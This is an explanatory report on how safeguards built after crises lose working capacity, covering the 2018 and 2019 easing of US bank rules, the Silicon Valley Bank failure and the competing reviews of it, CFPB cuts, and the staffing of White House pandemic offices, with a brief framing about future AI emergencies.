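# Why safeguards built after a crisis decay, from the Dodd-Frank rollbacks to the White House pandemic offices, and what this means for AI emergencies

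## What do governments build after a crisis, and how can it come undone?

A post-crisis fix is a rule, office, agency or fund that a government creates in response to a crisis, to prevent the next one or manage it better. A familiar American example is deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933 after thousands of banks had failed, and which still protects savers. Other fixes have weakened or ended. In some cases officials loosened the rules or didn't replace staff who left, and in one the White House closed an office two years before the kind of emergency it was meant to handle.

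Decay here means any loss of a fix's working capacity, whether or not the law behind it changes. The term is neutral, because some safeguards deserve to go. A rollback is a deliberate decision, by statute or by rule, to weaken or remove a fix. It counts as a recalibration when evidence shows that the fix's burdens outweigh the protection it provides, or that something better can replace it. People who argue about a particular rollback usually disagree about whether it meets that standard.

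Governments have begun to assemble the people, powers, information and plans they would need in an emergency caused by AI. The main evidence on how long such arrangements last comes from safeguards built after earlier crises.

### The financial crisis and the bank rules

Before 2008, large American banks and investment firms bought large amounts of mortgage debt, mostly with borrowed money, and they had to renew much of that borrowing every few days or weeks. When house prices fell, lenders refused to renew. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and within weeks Congress authorized up to $700 billion to steady the financial system. The big firms turned out to have very little capital to absorb losses, and no federal body was responsible for watching the system as a whole. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which directed the Federal Reserve,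 the US central bank, to apply enhanced prudential standards to large banks, meaning stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests. The act also created a council of regulators to look for system-wide threats, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to oversee products such as mortgages and student loans.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and creditors do. A bank might fund $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and other debt and $8 of capital. If $5 of the loans go bad, the owners lose $5 and everyone else can still get their money back. If $10 go bad, the capital is gone and the bank cannot repay $2 of what it owes. Banks would generally rather hold less capital. *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it as a relatively expensive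 source of funding. According to the report, a lower requirement cuts banks' costs and could increase lending, but too little capital raises the risk of failure. Regulators can change the requirement by changing the ratio of capital to assets. They can also change how banks count the assets, which is much harder for an outsider to notice, because many of the ratios give a risky loan more weight than a safe one.

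A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash, because depositors can withdraw their money in a day and most loans take years to be repaid. A liquidity requirement makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of withdrawals (30 days in the main US version). In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates what each large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement.

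All of that is regulation, which consists of written rules. In supervision, examiners check individual banks and make them correct faults, mostly out of public view.

### The pandemic and the White House offices

COVID-19 exposed poor coordination more than missing laws. The United States already had pandemic statutes, stockpiles and agencies, many of them created in response to earlier crises. An official of the health department's preparedness office recalls in the office's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) that on September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams had no clear direction on where to go, and some waited while the wider system worked out how to use them. Congress passed preparedness laws in 2002 and 2004. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, it combined these reforms and created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

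After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the White House set up a directorate for such emergencies, then closed it in 2018. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, tests were scarce, hospitals ran short of masks, and agencies had not settled who was in charge. President Biden's staff reopened the directorate in 2021. In December 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a separate White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). Goodman's CNN report, *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, traces the new office to the mistakes behind the poorly prepared response to COVID-19. When OPPR launched in 2023, it took over the duties of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*.

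The staff of the National Security Council, where the pandemic directorate sat, works directly for the president, who can reorganize it without asking Congress. Many of its members are on loan from other agencies, and many leave when the president does. An office there has access to the president but very little institutional memory. Creating an office by statute does not solve this problem. TIME reported in January 2025 that OPPR, which was created by statute, was losing more than half of its 18 staff as the Biden administration handed over to the Trump administration.

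Congress can also shrink an office without repealing any law, because most federal offices depend on appropriations that Congress normally grants year by year. A few agencies have funding insulation, meaning that they draw on other sources, such as fees from the firms they oversee or transfers from the Federal Reserve.

### How a fix loses force

The most visible way to undo a safeguard is to repeal it by statute. In the Banking Act of 1933, Congress separated ordinary deposit-taking banks from firms that underwrite and trade securities, and in 1999 it repealed the main barriers between them. It kept deposit insurance, which the same act had created. Congress can also narrow a law, as it did in 2018 when it exempted many mid-sized banks from the enhanced prudential standards.

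Regulators can achieve a similar result by rule, without a vote in Congress. In December 2025 they issued a final rule on the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk. The rule applies to the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important to the global financial system. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cut the requirement for the parent companies from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge that varies by bank. Together with five proposals that were still pending in April 2026, the rule would lower required Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money) by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank, so a bank that had to hold $100 would have to hold roughly $92 to $94. One change in the definition of capital would by itself raise the requirement for large banks below the top two tiers by 2.6%, but other changes more than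 offset it.

Supervision can weaken even when the rules don't change. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases after announcing new priorities in 2025 and 2026. After a change like that, a lender can have the same written duties but a much lower chance of being checked.

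The CFPB is also the example for loss of money, though the Trump administration's 2025 attempt to halt its funding failed in court. A federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026, and two other judges have issued similar decisions, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, one of the plaintiffs, dates the suit to December 2025 in *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The ruling therefore took about nine months, and an agency's staff can look for other jobs in that time.

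Staff may leave an office without any formal decision that anyone could challenge. The second Trump administration inherited six OPPR staff members, and all six had left by the end of June 2025, according to an article in Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders. The administration had not appointed a director. OPPR had become an emptied office, one that still exists in law but has few or no staff. A single vacancy can have the same effect on a smaller scale. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a public tracker, lists the post of US Coordinator for Global Health Security as vacant.

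The effects of mergers are harder to judge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, has combined its influenza and COVID-19 divisions to improve operational efficiency, according to the headline of CIDRAP's *CDC merges its flu, COVID divisions to ‘strengthen operational efficiency’*. A combined division might keep every scientist and lose only a duplicate layer of management, or it might neglect the smaller mission in favor of the larger one. Outsiders can't tell which from the announcement. The 2018 closure of the White House pandemic directorate was hard to judge for the same reason, because officials moved part of its work into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

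Finally, a safeguard's purpose can drift even when its staff and budget remain. After the September 11 attacks, Congress put the Federal Emergency Management Agency inside the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism dominated planning and grants, and preparation for natural disasters weakened. The agency handled Hurricane Katrina badly in 2005, and congressional investigators partly blamed that shift.

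### Existing in law and being able to act

An institution exists in law as long as the statute or order that created it remains in force. It has working capacity only if it has the people, money, information and authority to do its job. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) makes a related distinction between control and capacity, both of which a president needs to make policy through an agency. Control is the ability to set the agency's agenda and direct its staff. Bednar defines capacity as a well-managed team that knows both the subject and the process of making policy.

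An episode in biosecurity fits Bednar's point. In 2025 President Trump signed an order pausing "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to people, and gave the White House science office deadlines of up to 180 days to release new guidelines for researchers. A year later the guidelines had not appeared. One anonymous former official told NOTUS, in *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, that the people working on the issue kept changing. The delay may have had other causes, but the president wanted this policy, so his opposition cannot explain it.

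Capacity is the better measure of a fix because responding to a bank run or an outbreak takes trained people who can act that week. Measuring whether a fix remains in law would also miss most of the ways fixes decay. The CFPB is still on the list of federal agencies in December 2026, as it was in 2024, but GAO found that its staff fell by almost 40%, or 679 people, between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau has opened one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with a historical range of 8 to 56 a year. Its stated aims were to reduce regulatory burden and respect the legal limits on its authority. If the bureau had been overreaching, it should not have been using some of the capacity it lost. The loss counts as decay either way, and showing that it was also a recalibration would take separate evidence.

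Capacity is hard to observe. Even the peak size of OPPR, a small and much-discussed office, is uncertain. NOTUS reports 15 employees, TIME counted 18 in January 2025, Goodman reports about 20, and Think Global Health reports more than 20. The CFPB gave GAO's auditors documents and written answers to many of their questions, but did not answer those about supervisory trends and priorities.

Headcount can also be a poor measure of what was lost when work moves elsewhere. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. If they were doing it well, the loss would be smaller than the empty rooms at OPPR suggest. The former officials NOTUS interviewed thought the government was at risk of being underprepared, though several of them had worked in the system they were defending. A fair assessment has to establish who, if anyone, now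 does the work.

Legal existence still has some value, mainly because it makes an office easier to revive. In July 2026, with several outbreaks under way, the White House put Sara Brenner, an official on loan from the health department, in charge of its pandemic office, OPPR, without needing a new law. But a one-person office is fragile. On November 30, 2026, the administration named Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. The wire story, ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), does not mention who would run OPPR.

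### The main institutions, 1933 to December 2026

| Created | Institution | Founding crisis | Legal basis | Source of money | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits | Bank failures of the Great Depression | Banking Act of 1933 | Premiums from insured banks | Operating |
| 1967 | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents | No single crisis; a long series of transport accidents | Statute of 1966; full independence under a 1974 act | Annual appropriations | Operating |
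| 2006 | ASPR, the health department's preparedness office | September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act | Mainly annual appropriations | Operating |
| 2010 | Enhanced prudential standards for large banks | Financial crisis of 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act and Federal Reserve rules | None of their own; the Federal Reserve applies them | In force for fewer banks since 2018; regulators have loosened related capital rules since 2025 |
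| 2010 | CFPB | Financial crisis of 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | Federal Reserve transfers | Staff down almost 40% by July 2026; a plan to cut 67% of the workforce is in litigation |
| 2016 | National Security Council pandemic directorate | Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 | President's decision | White House budget and staff on loan | Closed 2018, reopened 2021, empty after July 2025; one specialist back at the Council in 2026 |
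| 2022 | OPPR | COVID-19 | PREVENT Pandemics Act | Annual appropriations | Empty from mid-2025; one official from July 2026, whom the administration named to another post on November 30 |

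## Did the 2018 easing of bank rules bring down Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023, less than five years after Congress loosened the rules for banks of its size. Its failure is probably the best-documented test of whether a rollback did harm. The result is hard to interpret because Congress changed the statute, the Federal Reserve rewrote its rules and bank examiners grew more hesitant, all within a few years. The evidence is fairly strong that these changes left SVB with less protection and delayed close supervision by at least three years. Nobody has shown that the older rules would have saved the bank, and there is some numerical evidence that they would not have.

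### What Congress changed in 2018

The Dodd-Frank Act applied its enhanced prudential standards to any bank holding company (the parent company of a bank) with more than $50 billion in assets. Regional banks objected that this threshold put them in the same class as Wall Street firms many times their size, and SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise it. Congress did so in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31 in March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 in May. Seventeen senators from the Democratic caucus and 33 House Democrats voted for it.

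The law raised the threshold for automatic coverage by the enhanced standards to $250 billion in assets and exempted banks below $100 billion. Congress let the Fed apply any of the standards to banks in between if it thought financial stability or a bank's own soundness called for them. The law also freed banks below $250 billion from running annual stress tests on themselves, which SVB had been required to do since 2014.

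Congress also made a smaller change, replacing "may" with "shall" in the Dodd-Frank provision that let the Fed vary the standards according to a bank's size and risk. The Fed now had to do some tailoring, but the law did not specify how much, which matters to the later argument about blame.

### What the Fed chose in 2019

The Fed's board voted four to one in October 2019 to adopt its tailoring rules. By the Fed's later account, the rules sorted large banks into four categories by size and by risk measures such as foreign business and short-term borrowing. SVB eventually fell into Category IV, which had the lightest requirements. Randal Quarles, then the vice chair for supervision (the board member who leads bank oversight), had steered the rules through. Michelle Bowman, who now holds that post, voted in favor, and Lael Brainard dissented.

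A Category IV bank had to hold a buffer of liquid assets, which it sized using its own stress test. It was exempt from the standard liquidity coverage ratio unless it relied on at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which comes mostly from financial markets and institutions rather than ordinary savers. The Fed would stress-test it every two years instead of every year. It could also leave unrealized losses on its bonds out of its reported capital.

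Congress had not required any of these choices for a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. Separate capital rules governed the treatment of bond losses, and the 2018 law did not change that treatment.

In July 2018 the Fed also raised, with less publicity, the size at which a bank moved into its large-bank supervision group from $50 billion to $100 billion, to match the new law. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review of the failure, which Michael Barr led as vice chair for supervision, puts the resulting delay in closer supervision of SVB at three years or more. Because of transition periods, SVB's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, even though its average assets had crossed $100 billion in June 2021.

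### How the bank failed

SVB's customers were mostly start-ups, which raised a lot of money from investors in 2020 and 2021 and deposited it at the bank. SVB's assets grew 198% from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33% for 19 banks of similar size, according to GAO figures in the ABA Banking Journal (2023). About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, because federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). If the bank might fail, a company with $10 million there risks far more by staying than by withdrawing early. Many of SVB's depositors also shared venture capital investors, so they were likely to withdraw together.

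The bank put most of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were close to zero. When rates rise, the price of an existing bond falls, because new bonds pay more. If new bonds pay 4% a year, a buyer will offer only about $80 for a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays 1.5%. The owner can still get the full $100 by holding the bond for ten years, but loses about $20 if forced to sell now. The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 4.5% by February 2023.

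How such losses appear on a bank's balance sheet depends on how the bank labels the bonds. It lists "available for sale" bonds at market price and "held to maturity" bonds at roughly what it paid for them. At the end of 2022, SVB's available-for-sale bonds were worth $2.5 billion less than their cost, and its held-to-maturity bonds about $15 billion less. Its core capital (shareholders' money) was $13.7 billion.

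Barr's team put the bank's managers and directors first among the causes. SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with one breach by changing their risk model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank as rates rose. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and not on any measure of risk.

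On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on March 10, which would have brought the total to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, by comparison, lost about $19 billion of deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

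A bank in this position can normally borrow from the Fed's discount window, a standing facility for emergency loans. SVB had not tested its access in 2022 and did not have the right collateral in place. Barr's team thought that better preparation would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly.

California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10, and federal officials then protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. GAO put the estimated cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund at $22.5 billion, a figure that also covers Signature Bank of New York, which failed on March 12.

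### What the older rules would have required

Barr's team tested SVB's reported data against the rules that would have covered the bank without the 2018 and 2019 changes. The table shows the main results.

| Requirement | Under the older framework | Under the rules in March 2023 | SVB's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | At least 100%, with quarterly public disclosure | None yet | 91% in December 2022 ($8 billion short); 83% in February 2023 ($14 billion short) |
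| Net stable funding ratio, a similar test over one year | At least 100% | None yet | Above 100% |
| Unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds | Deducted from capital | Left out at the bank's choice | Capital $1.9 billion lower; ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% |
| Fed stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 | Never took one |
| Company-run stress test | Twice a year | None | No requirement after 2018 |
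| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly | Failed repeatedly from July 2022 |
| Wind-down plan for the parent company | Due from July 2019 | None | Plan for the bank only, filed December 2022 |

The liquidity coverage ratio is the most important measure. It divides a bank's liquid assets by its expected net outflows over 30 days of stress. SVB's full ratio was below 100% at every month-end from March 2022 to February 2023, falling to 73% in September 2022.

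Closing the $14 billion gap would have covered about a tenth of the run, in which SVB faced demands for more than $140 billion in two days. If $14 billion was about 17% of the requirement, the rule assumed net outflows of roughly $80 billion over a month. The rule also counts long-dated government bonds as liquid assets at their market price, so a bank could satisfy it and still carry heavy interest-rate risk.

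The better argument for the older rule is that it would have forced SVB's managers to respond earlier and in public. The bank would have fallen just short of the requirement in March 2022, when rates had barely begun to rise, and well short by the summer. Managers could then have sold bonds while the losses were smaller, or raised capital from investors who weren't yet alarmed. Barr's team thought the bank might have managed its liquidity more actively under the rule. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate what these managers would have done.

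The liquidity comparison also depends on which version of the older ratio would have applied to SVB. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by bankregblog, explains that the full ratio applied only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. Other banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced a version set at about 70% of the full requirement. SVB never reached $250 billion, but its foreign exposure had been above $10 billion since the second quarter of 2020, so Barr's team applied the full ratio. On the Fed's estimates, SVB would have passed the 70% version in every month of the year before it failed, with ratios of 102% to 103%. Barr's team acknowledged that a bank that wanted to avoid the stricter rule might have trimmed its foreign business to stay under $10 billion. The same threshold also determined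 whether a bank had to deduct bond losses from its capital.

That deduction would have lowered SVB's core capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to pay dividends and bonuses without restrictions. But if the losses had already been counted, the bond sale of March 8 would have left reported capital almost unchanged, and the announcement might have frightened fewer people. However, investors could already find the same losses in the bank's published accounts, and many had not reacted to them.

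Neither set of rules counted the much larger losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which after tax would have wiped out nearly all of the bank's remaining core capital. Bowman said in 2024 that there was no evidence that capital contributed to SVB's failure (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2024). She was right that the bank comfortably met its capital requirements. But those requirements left out $15 billion of losses, so meeting them was poor evidence that the bank could repay everyone, which is what its depositors were trying to work out.

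The Fed's stress tests are the weakest part of the case for the older rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed assumed in its severe scenario for 2022 that interest rates on government bonds would fall. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that test. The tests the bank once had to run on itself might have been more useful, because the older rules required scenarios built around its own risks.

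### What examiners saw and what they did

SVB's examiners had seen many of its problems. From 2019, the Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings of fault to the bank and its parent, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. Examiners criticized how SVB measured its interest-rate risk but didn't tell it to reduce that risk, which was the central problem. Bowman said in a November 2026 speech that none of the 54 findings required SVB to shorten the maturities of its bonds or restructure the ones it meant to hold to maturity, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026).

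Supervisors were also slow to lower SVB's ratings. Examiners rated its liquidity "strong" in May 2021 and still satisfactory in August 2022, even though a new team had found foundational weaknesses in November 2021. Staff on that team wondered whether they could reasonably downgrade a bank that had been rated satisfactory only months before. When SVB failed its internal liquidity tests in 2022, supervisors accepted the description of the shortfall as "operational". Barr's team concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and that examiners should have demanded an immediate fix.

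Supervisors discounted a correct warning from SVB's internal liquidity test, and the earlier rollback made that mistake more serious. Meeting documents in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* chapter show that large-bank supervisors were paying special attention to internal tests because the Fed had relaxed or removed the standard liquidity ratio for some banks in 2019.

In the second half of 2022, supervisors began drafting an informal enforcement agreement with SVB. They spent more than seven months on it, and the bank failed before they could deliver it. GAO blamed such delays partly on vague procedures. The Fed's instructions on when to escalate were "often not clear or specific" and often gave examiners no measurable criteria, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23* (2024). GAO also urged Congress to consider requiring regulators to act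 on warning signs such as interest-rate risk or poor management. Existing law requires them to act mainly when a bank's capital runs low, and SVB's reported capital never did.

The reason the examiners were so hesitant is more disputed. In interviews with Barr's team, staff repeatedly described pressure under Quarles to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing them, but they could not point to a written policy. These recollections come from people whose own work was under review, which gave them a reason to blame their superiors.

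Some of the records support them, though. Scheduled examination hours for SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. Across the Fed, supervision headcount fell 3% from 2016 to 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew 37%. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. When SVB entered the large-bank group that year, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20, which suggests how much supervision the higher threshold had postponed.

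### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

Barr's team reached four main conclusions in April 2023. SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and when they found faults, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The fourth conclusion was that the Fed's tailoring rules and its softer supervisory stance had lowered standards and made examiners less assertive.

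Barr's team wrote in its review that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The team also warned that it is difficult to judge from a single event how much each cause contributed.

The review's obvious limitation is that the Fed was examining itself. Barr had been vice chair for supervision since July 2022, so he oversaw an account that covered eight months of his own tenure and placed much of the policy blame on his predecessor's. This is a reason to treat the review's account of supervisory culture, which rests heavily on staff interviews, more cautiously than its liquidity figures.

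The conservative American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objected instead that the Fed had blamed the 2018 reform when it should have blamed inflation and its own tightening of financial conditions. Rising rates certainly caused the bond losses. But every American bank faced the same rates and very few failed, so the rate increases better explain when SVB got into trouble than why it fared worse than most other banks.

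The critics' case may be stronger in the version a witness gave the House Oversight Committee (2023). He thought supervisors already had considerable powers but had spread their attention over matters closer to management consulting, when they should have concentrated on core financial risks. The record fits that description well, since none of the 54 findings required SVB to change the maturity of its bonds.

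A September 2023 review by the Fed's inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, also put the bank's management first among the causes and faulted supervision that had not kept pace with SVB's growth. The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, notes that the review criticized the poorly handled transfer of SVB from one group of examiners to another. In a February 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, Democratic senators cite both the Barr review and the inspector general for the view that the 2019 tailoring rule was a key contributor to the failure. The Barr review includes the rule in its list of four factors but does not estimate how much difference it made.

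The reviewers also disagreed about why the run was so fast. California's regulator pointed to digital banking and social media, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's (2023) summary of the official reports, and Barr's team described the coordinated withdrawals as "fueled by social media". The review the Fed commissioned in 2026 rejected this explanation.

### The Starling review

Bowman never accepted the 2023 account. She asked for an outside investigation in June 2023, according to her *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). That October she complained that the Fed's internal reviews had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). After she became vice chair for supervision in 2025, the Fed hired Starling, a consulting firm that specializes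 in organizational behavior. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page explains that internal staff did the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. That criticism is reasonable, because Barr's team finished in about seven weeks.

Bowman presented Starling's initial findings in London on September 18, 2026. Once reports that Starling concluded supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022, and that it blamed a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Examiners believed doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong, and they were unsure who had authority to decide. A separate analysis for Starling found that 96% of the social media activity about the run came after the bank's failure was inevitable.

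Bowman also said that the "regulatory tailoring mandate" had not caused the delays in supervisory action. Some coverage reported this as a finding that the 2018 law played no part in the failure, but the statement covers only why supervisors were slow. It could be true even if SVB would have held more liquid assets under the older rules. "Mandate" also refers to the instruction from Congress, so the statement doesn't address the effects of how the Fed chose to carry it out.

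Starling also cleared Quarles, but Bowman's argument for this is weak. She noted that he had stepped down in October 2021, before the bank's vulnerabilities became most apparent. But the disputed policies date from 2018 to 2021, and the complaint is that they changed habits that outlasted him. His departure does show that later officials had well over a year to change course, a period that includes Barr's first months in the job.

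Critics have questioned Starling's independence since the Fed hired it. In a June 2026 letter, senators describe the firm as deeply connected to Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rules, and note that Bowman voted for those rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In another letter, senators objected that Gary Cohn, who led the National Economic Council in President Trump's first term, advises the firm, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Question Fed Vice Chair Over New Review of Bank Failures*. Bowman had also written an article for one of Starling's report series. Starling's first findings agree with the explanation Bowman had already given when she announced the review in March 2026, that the collapse was "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*).

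Starling's Stephen Scott has answered that the work is about "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The firm may also have had trouble getting information, since Bowman said in June that some Fed officials were refusing to comply with the investigation (The Capitol Forum, 2026, *Financials Friday*). A July letter to the inspector general, also on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) site, asked whether a new review was a waste of public money after at least three by government bodies. It also noted reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and wanted better contract terms.

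The complaint about duplication gained some support in September. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Starling's first release assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. A fresh reading of old evidence can be valuable, but it doesn't independently confirm that evidence. The Fed did not publish the full document, and Starling said it could not share it without its client's permission. Outsiders therefore can't check how the firm ruled out tailoring as a cause of the delays, the finding that departs most from the Barr review.

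There was still no sign of a final report in early December 2026. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bowman described a second interim review in testimony the Fed posted on November 30. In that review, Starling found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not resolved the bank's vulnerabilities. It attributed this to the division of authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional Reserve Banks, which carry out most examinations. The first findings had described staff who knew about the problems and did not act on them. The two accounts can be reconciled if "action" means issuing findings without enforcing them, but the emphasis has shifted from the examiners' culture to how the Fed divides authority.

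In the second review, the four people who had held the vice chair's post or performed its functions also described its authority. Three saw it as executive, and one saw it as shared across the Federal Reserve System. If the three are right, the tone a vice chair sets is more likely to affect how examiners behave.

### Dividing the blame between the law, the rules and the supervisors

The 2018 law is the hardest of these to tie directly to the failure. SVB had about $212 billion in assets when it collapsed, and the law still allowed the Fed to apply all the enhanced standards to a bank of that size. The law itself removed the company-run stress tests and the automatic coverage that would have applied while the bank grew from $50 billion to $100 billion. Several more years under stricter standards might have forced SVB to build better risk management before its deposits surged, but nobody has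 measured that effect, and the bank's managers ignored plenty of other warnings. The bipartisan vote probably had a political influence as well, because it showed regulators that Congress wanted lighter regulation.

The evidence about the Fed's own rules is much more specific. Without the Fed board's 2019 decisions, SVB would have been short of the liquidity requirement for a year before it failed and would have reported $1.9 billion less capital. This supports the argument in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) that the board's decisions made the conditions for the failure possible. It does not show that different decisions would have prevented the failure, because the estimated liquidity shortfall was small compared with the run, and the stricter requirements would have applied only because of SVB's foreign exposure, which the bank might have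 reduced.

Barr's team, the inspector general, GAO and Starling disagree on most other points, but all found that examiners were too slow. Examiners could have pressed SVB to reduce its interest-rate risk under either set of rules, and the bank was failing a liquidity test that the 2019 rules had kept. Better supervision in 2022 is therefore the most plausible single change outside the bank that could have changed the outcome.

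The easing may still have done harm, because the Fed eased supervision as well as the written rules. Strict rules give some protection when examiners are timid, since a bank that misses a published ratio has to respond even if nobody presses it. Assertive examiners can also make up for a loose rule. SVB had neither strict rules nor assertive examiners for most of its growth. The main open factual question is how much of the examiners' timidity came from the policy shift under Quarles and how much was there already. Starling's unpublished work is the most likely source of new evidence.

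The answer affects what the Fed should do next. Bowman has cut its supervision division by about 30%, and examination teams must now send senior officials monthly reports on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. A smaller staff with clearer responsibilities could do better than the old one if the main problems were confusion over who had authority and fear of making mistakes. But if examiners were slow because they had too few hours and expected no support from above, the cuts will make a similar failure more likely.

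## How much of the post-2008 bank regime remains?

Most of the regime still stands. Congress has not repealed any of its main parts, and large banks must hold far more capital than they did before 2008. Regulators tried to tighten the rules after the bank failures of 2023, but since 2025 they have loosened the leverage rule and the stress tests and proposed further cuts to required capital. Resolution plans and the government's power to wind up a large failing financial firm have changed less. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created to watch for system-wide threats, still exists, as does its research office, but the council has stopped using its strongest power.

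### The tightening that failed

In July 2023, four months after SVB collapsed, the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The proposal would have completed Basel III, the international standards that regulators negotiated after the 2008 crisis. The agencies had planned most of it before SVB failed, but the failure gave them another reason to include mid-sized banks.

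Published figures conflict on the size of the increase. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 9%. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* gives 16% for the 2023 proposal and 9% for a softer 2024 version, which covered the largest banks. The agencies also estimated 16% in 2023, so the Congressional Research Service's figure is probably for the 2024 version.

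Banks fought the proposal with television advertisements, comment letters and the threat of a lawsuit. They argued that it would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. Some housing and civil rights groups also worried about mortgage costs, which made the campaign harder to dismiss as self-interest. At a December 2025 hearing, the Republican chairman of a House banking subcommittee recalled that the proposal had drawn criticism from both sides of the political spectrum, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

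Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined the softer version in September 2024. The agencies had not agreed on it when Donald Trump won the election that November, and they never issued it. New proposals in March 2026 rescinded the 2023 plan, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). By December 2026, regulators had not put into force any general increase in capital requirements in response to the 2023 failures.

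### The leverage rule

A leverage ratio doesn't adjust for risk, so a bank under a 5% ratio needs $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, whether it holds Treasury bonds or risky loans. This protects against the mistake of 2008, when banks and regulators treated many mortgage securities as much safer than they were. But if the leverage ratio is the requirement that limits a bank, the bank can swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital.

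The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC relied on that second point when they loosened the enhanced leverage ratio for the eight largest US banks in November 2025. In *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), they argued that the ratio should be a backstop to the risk-based rules. They also worried that it discouraged big banks from trading in the Treasury bond market, which many other markets depend on. The change took effect on April 1, 2026.

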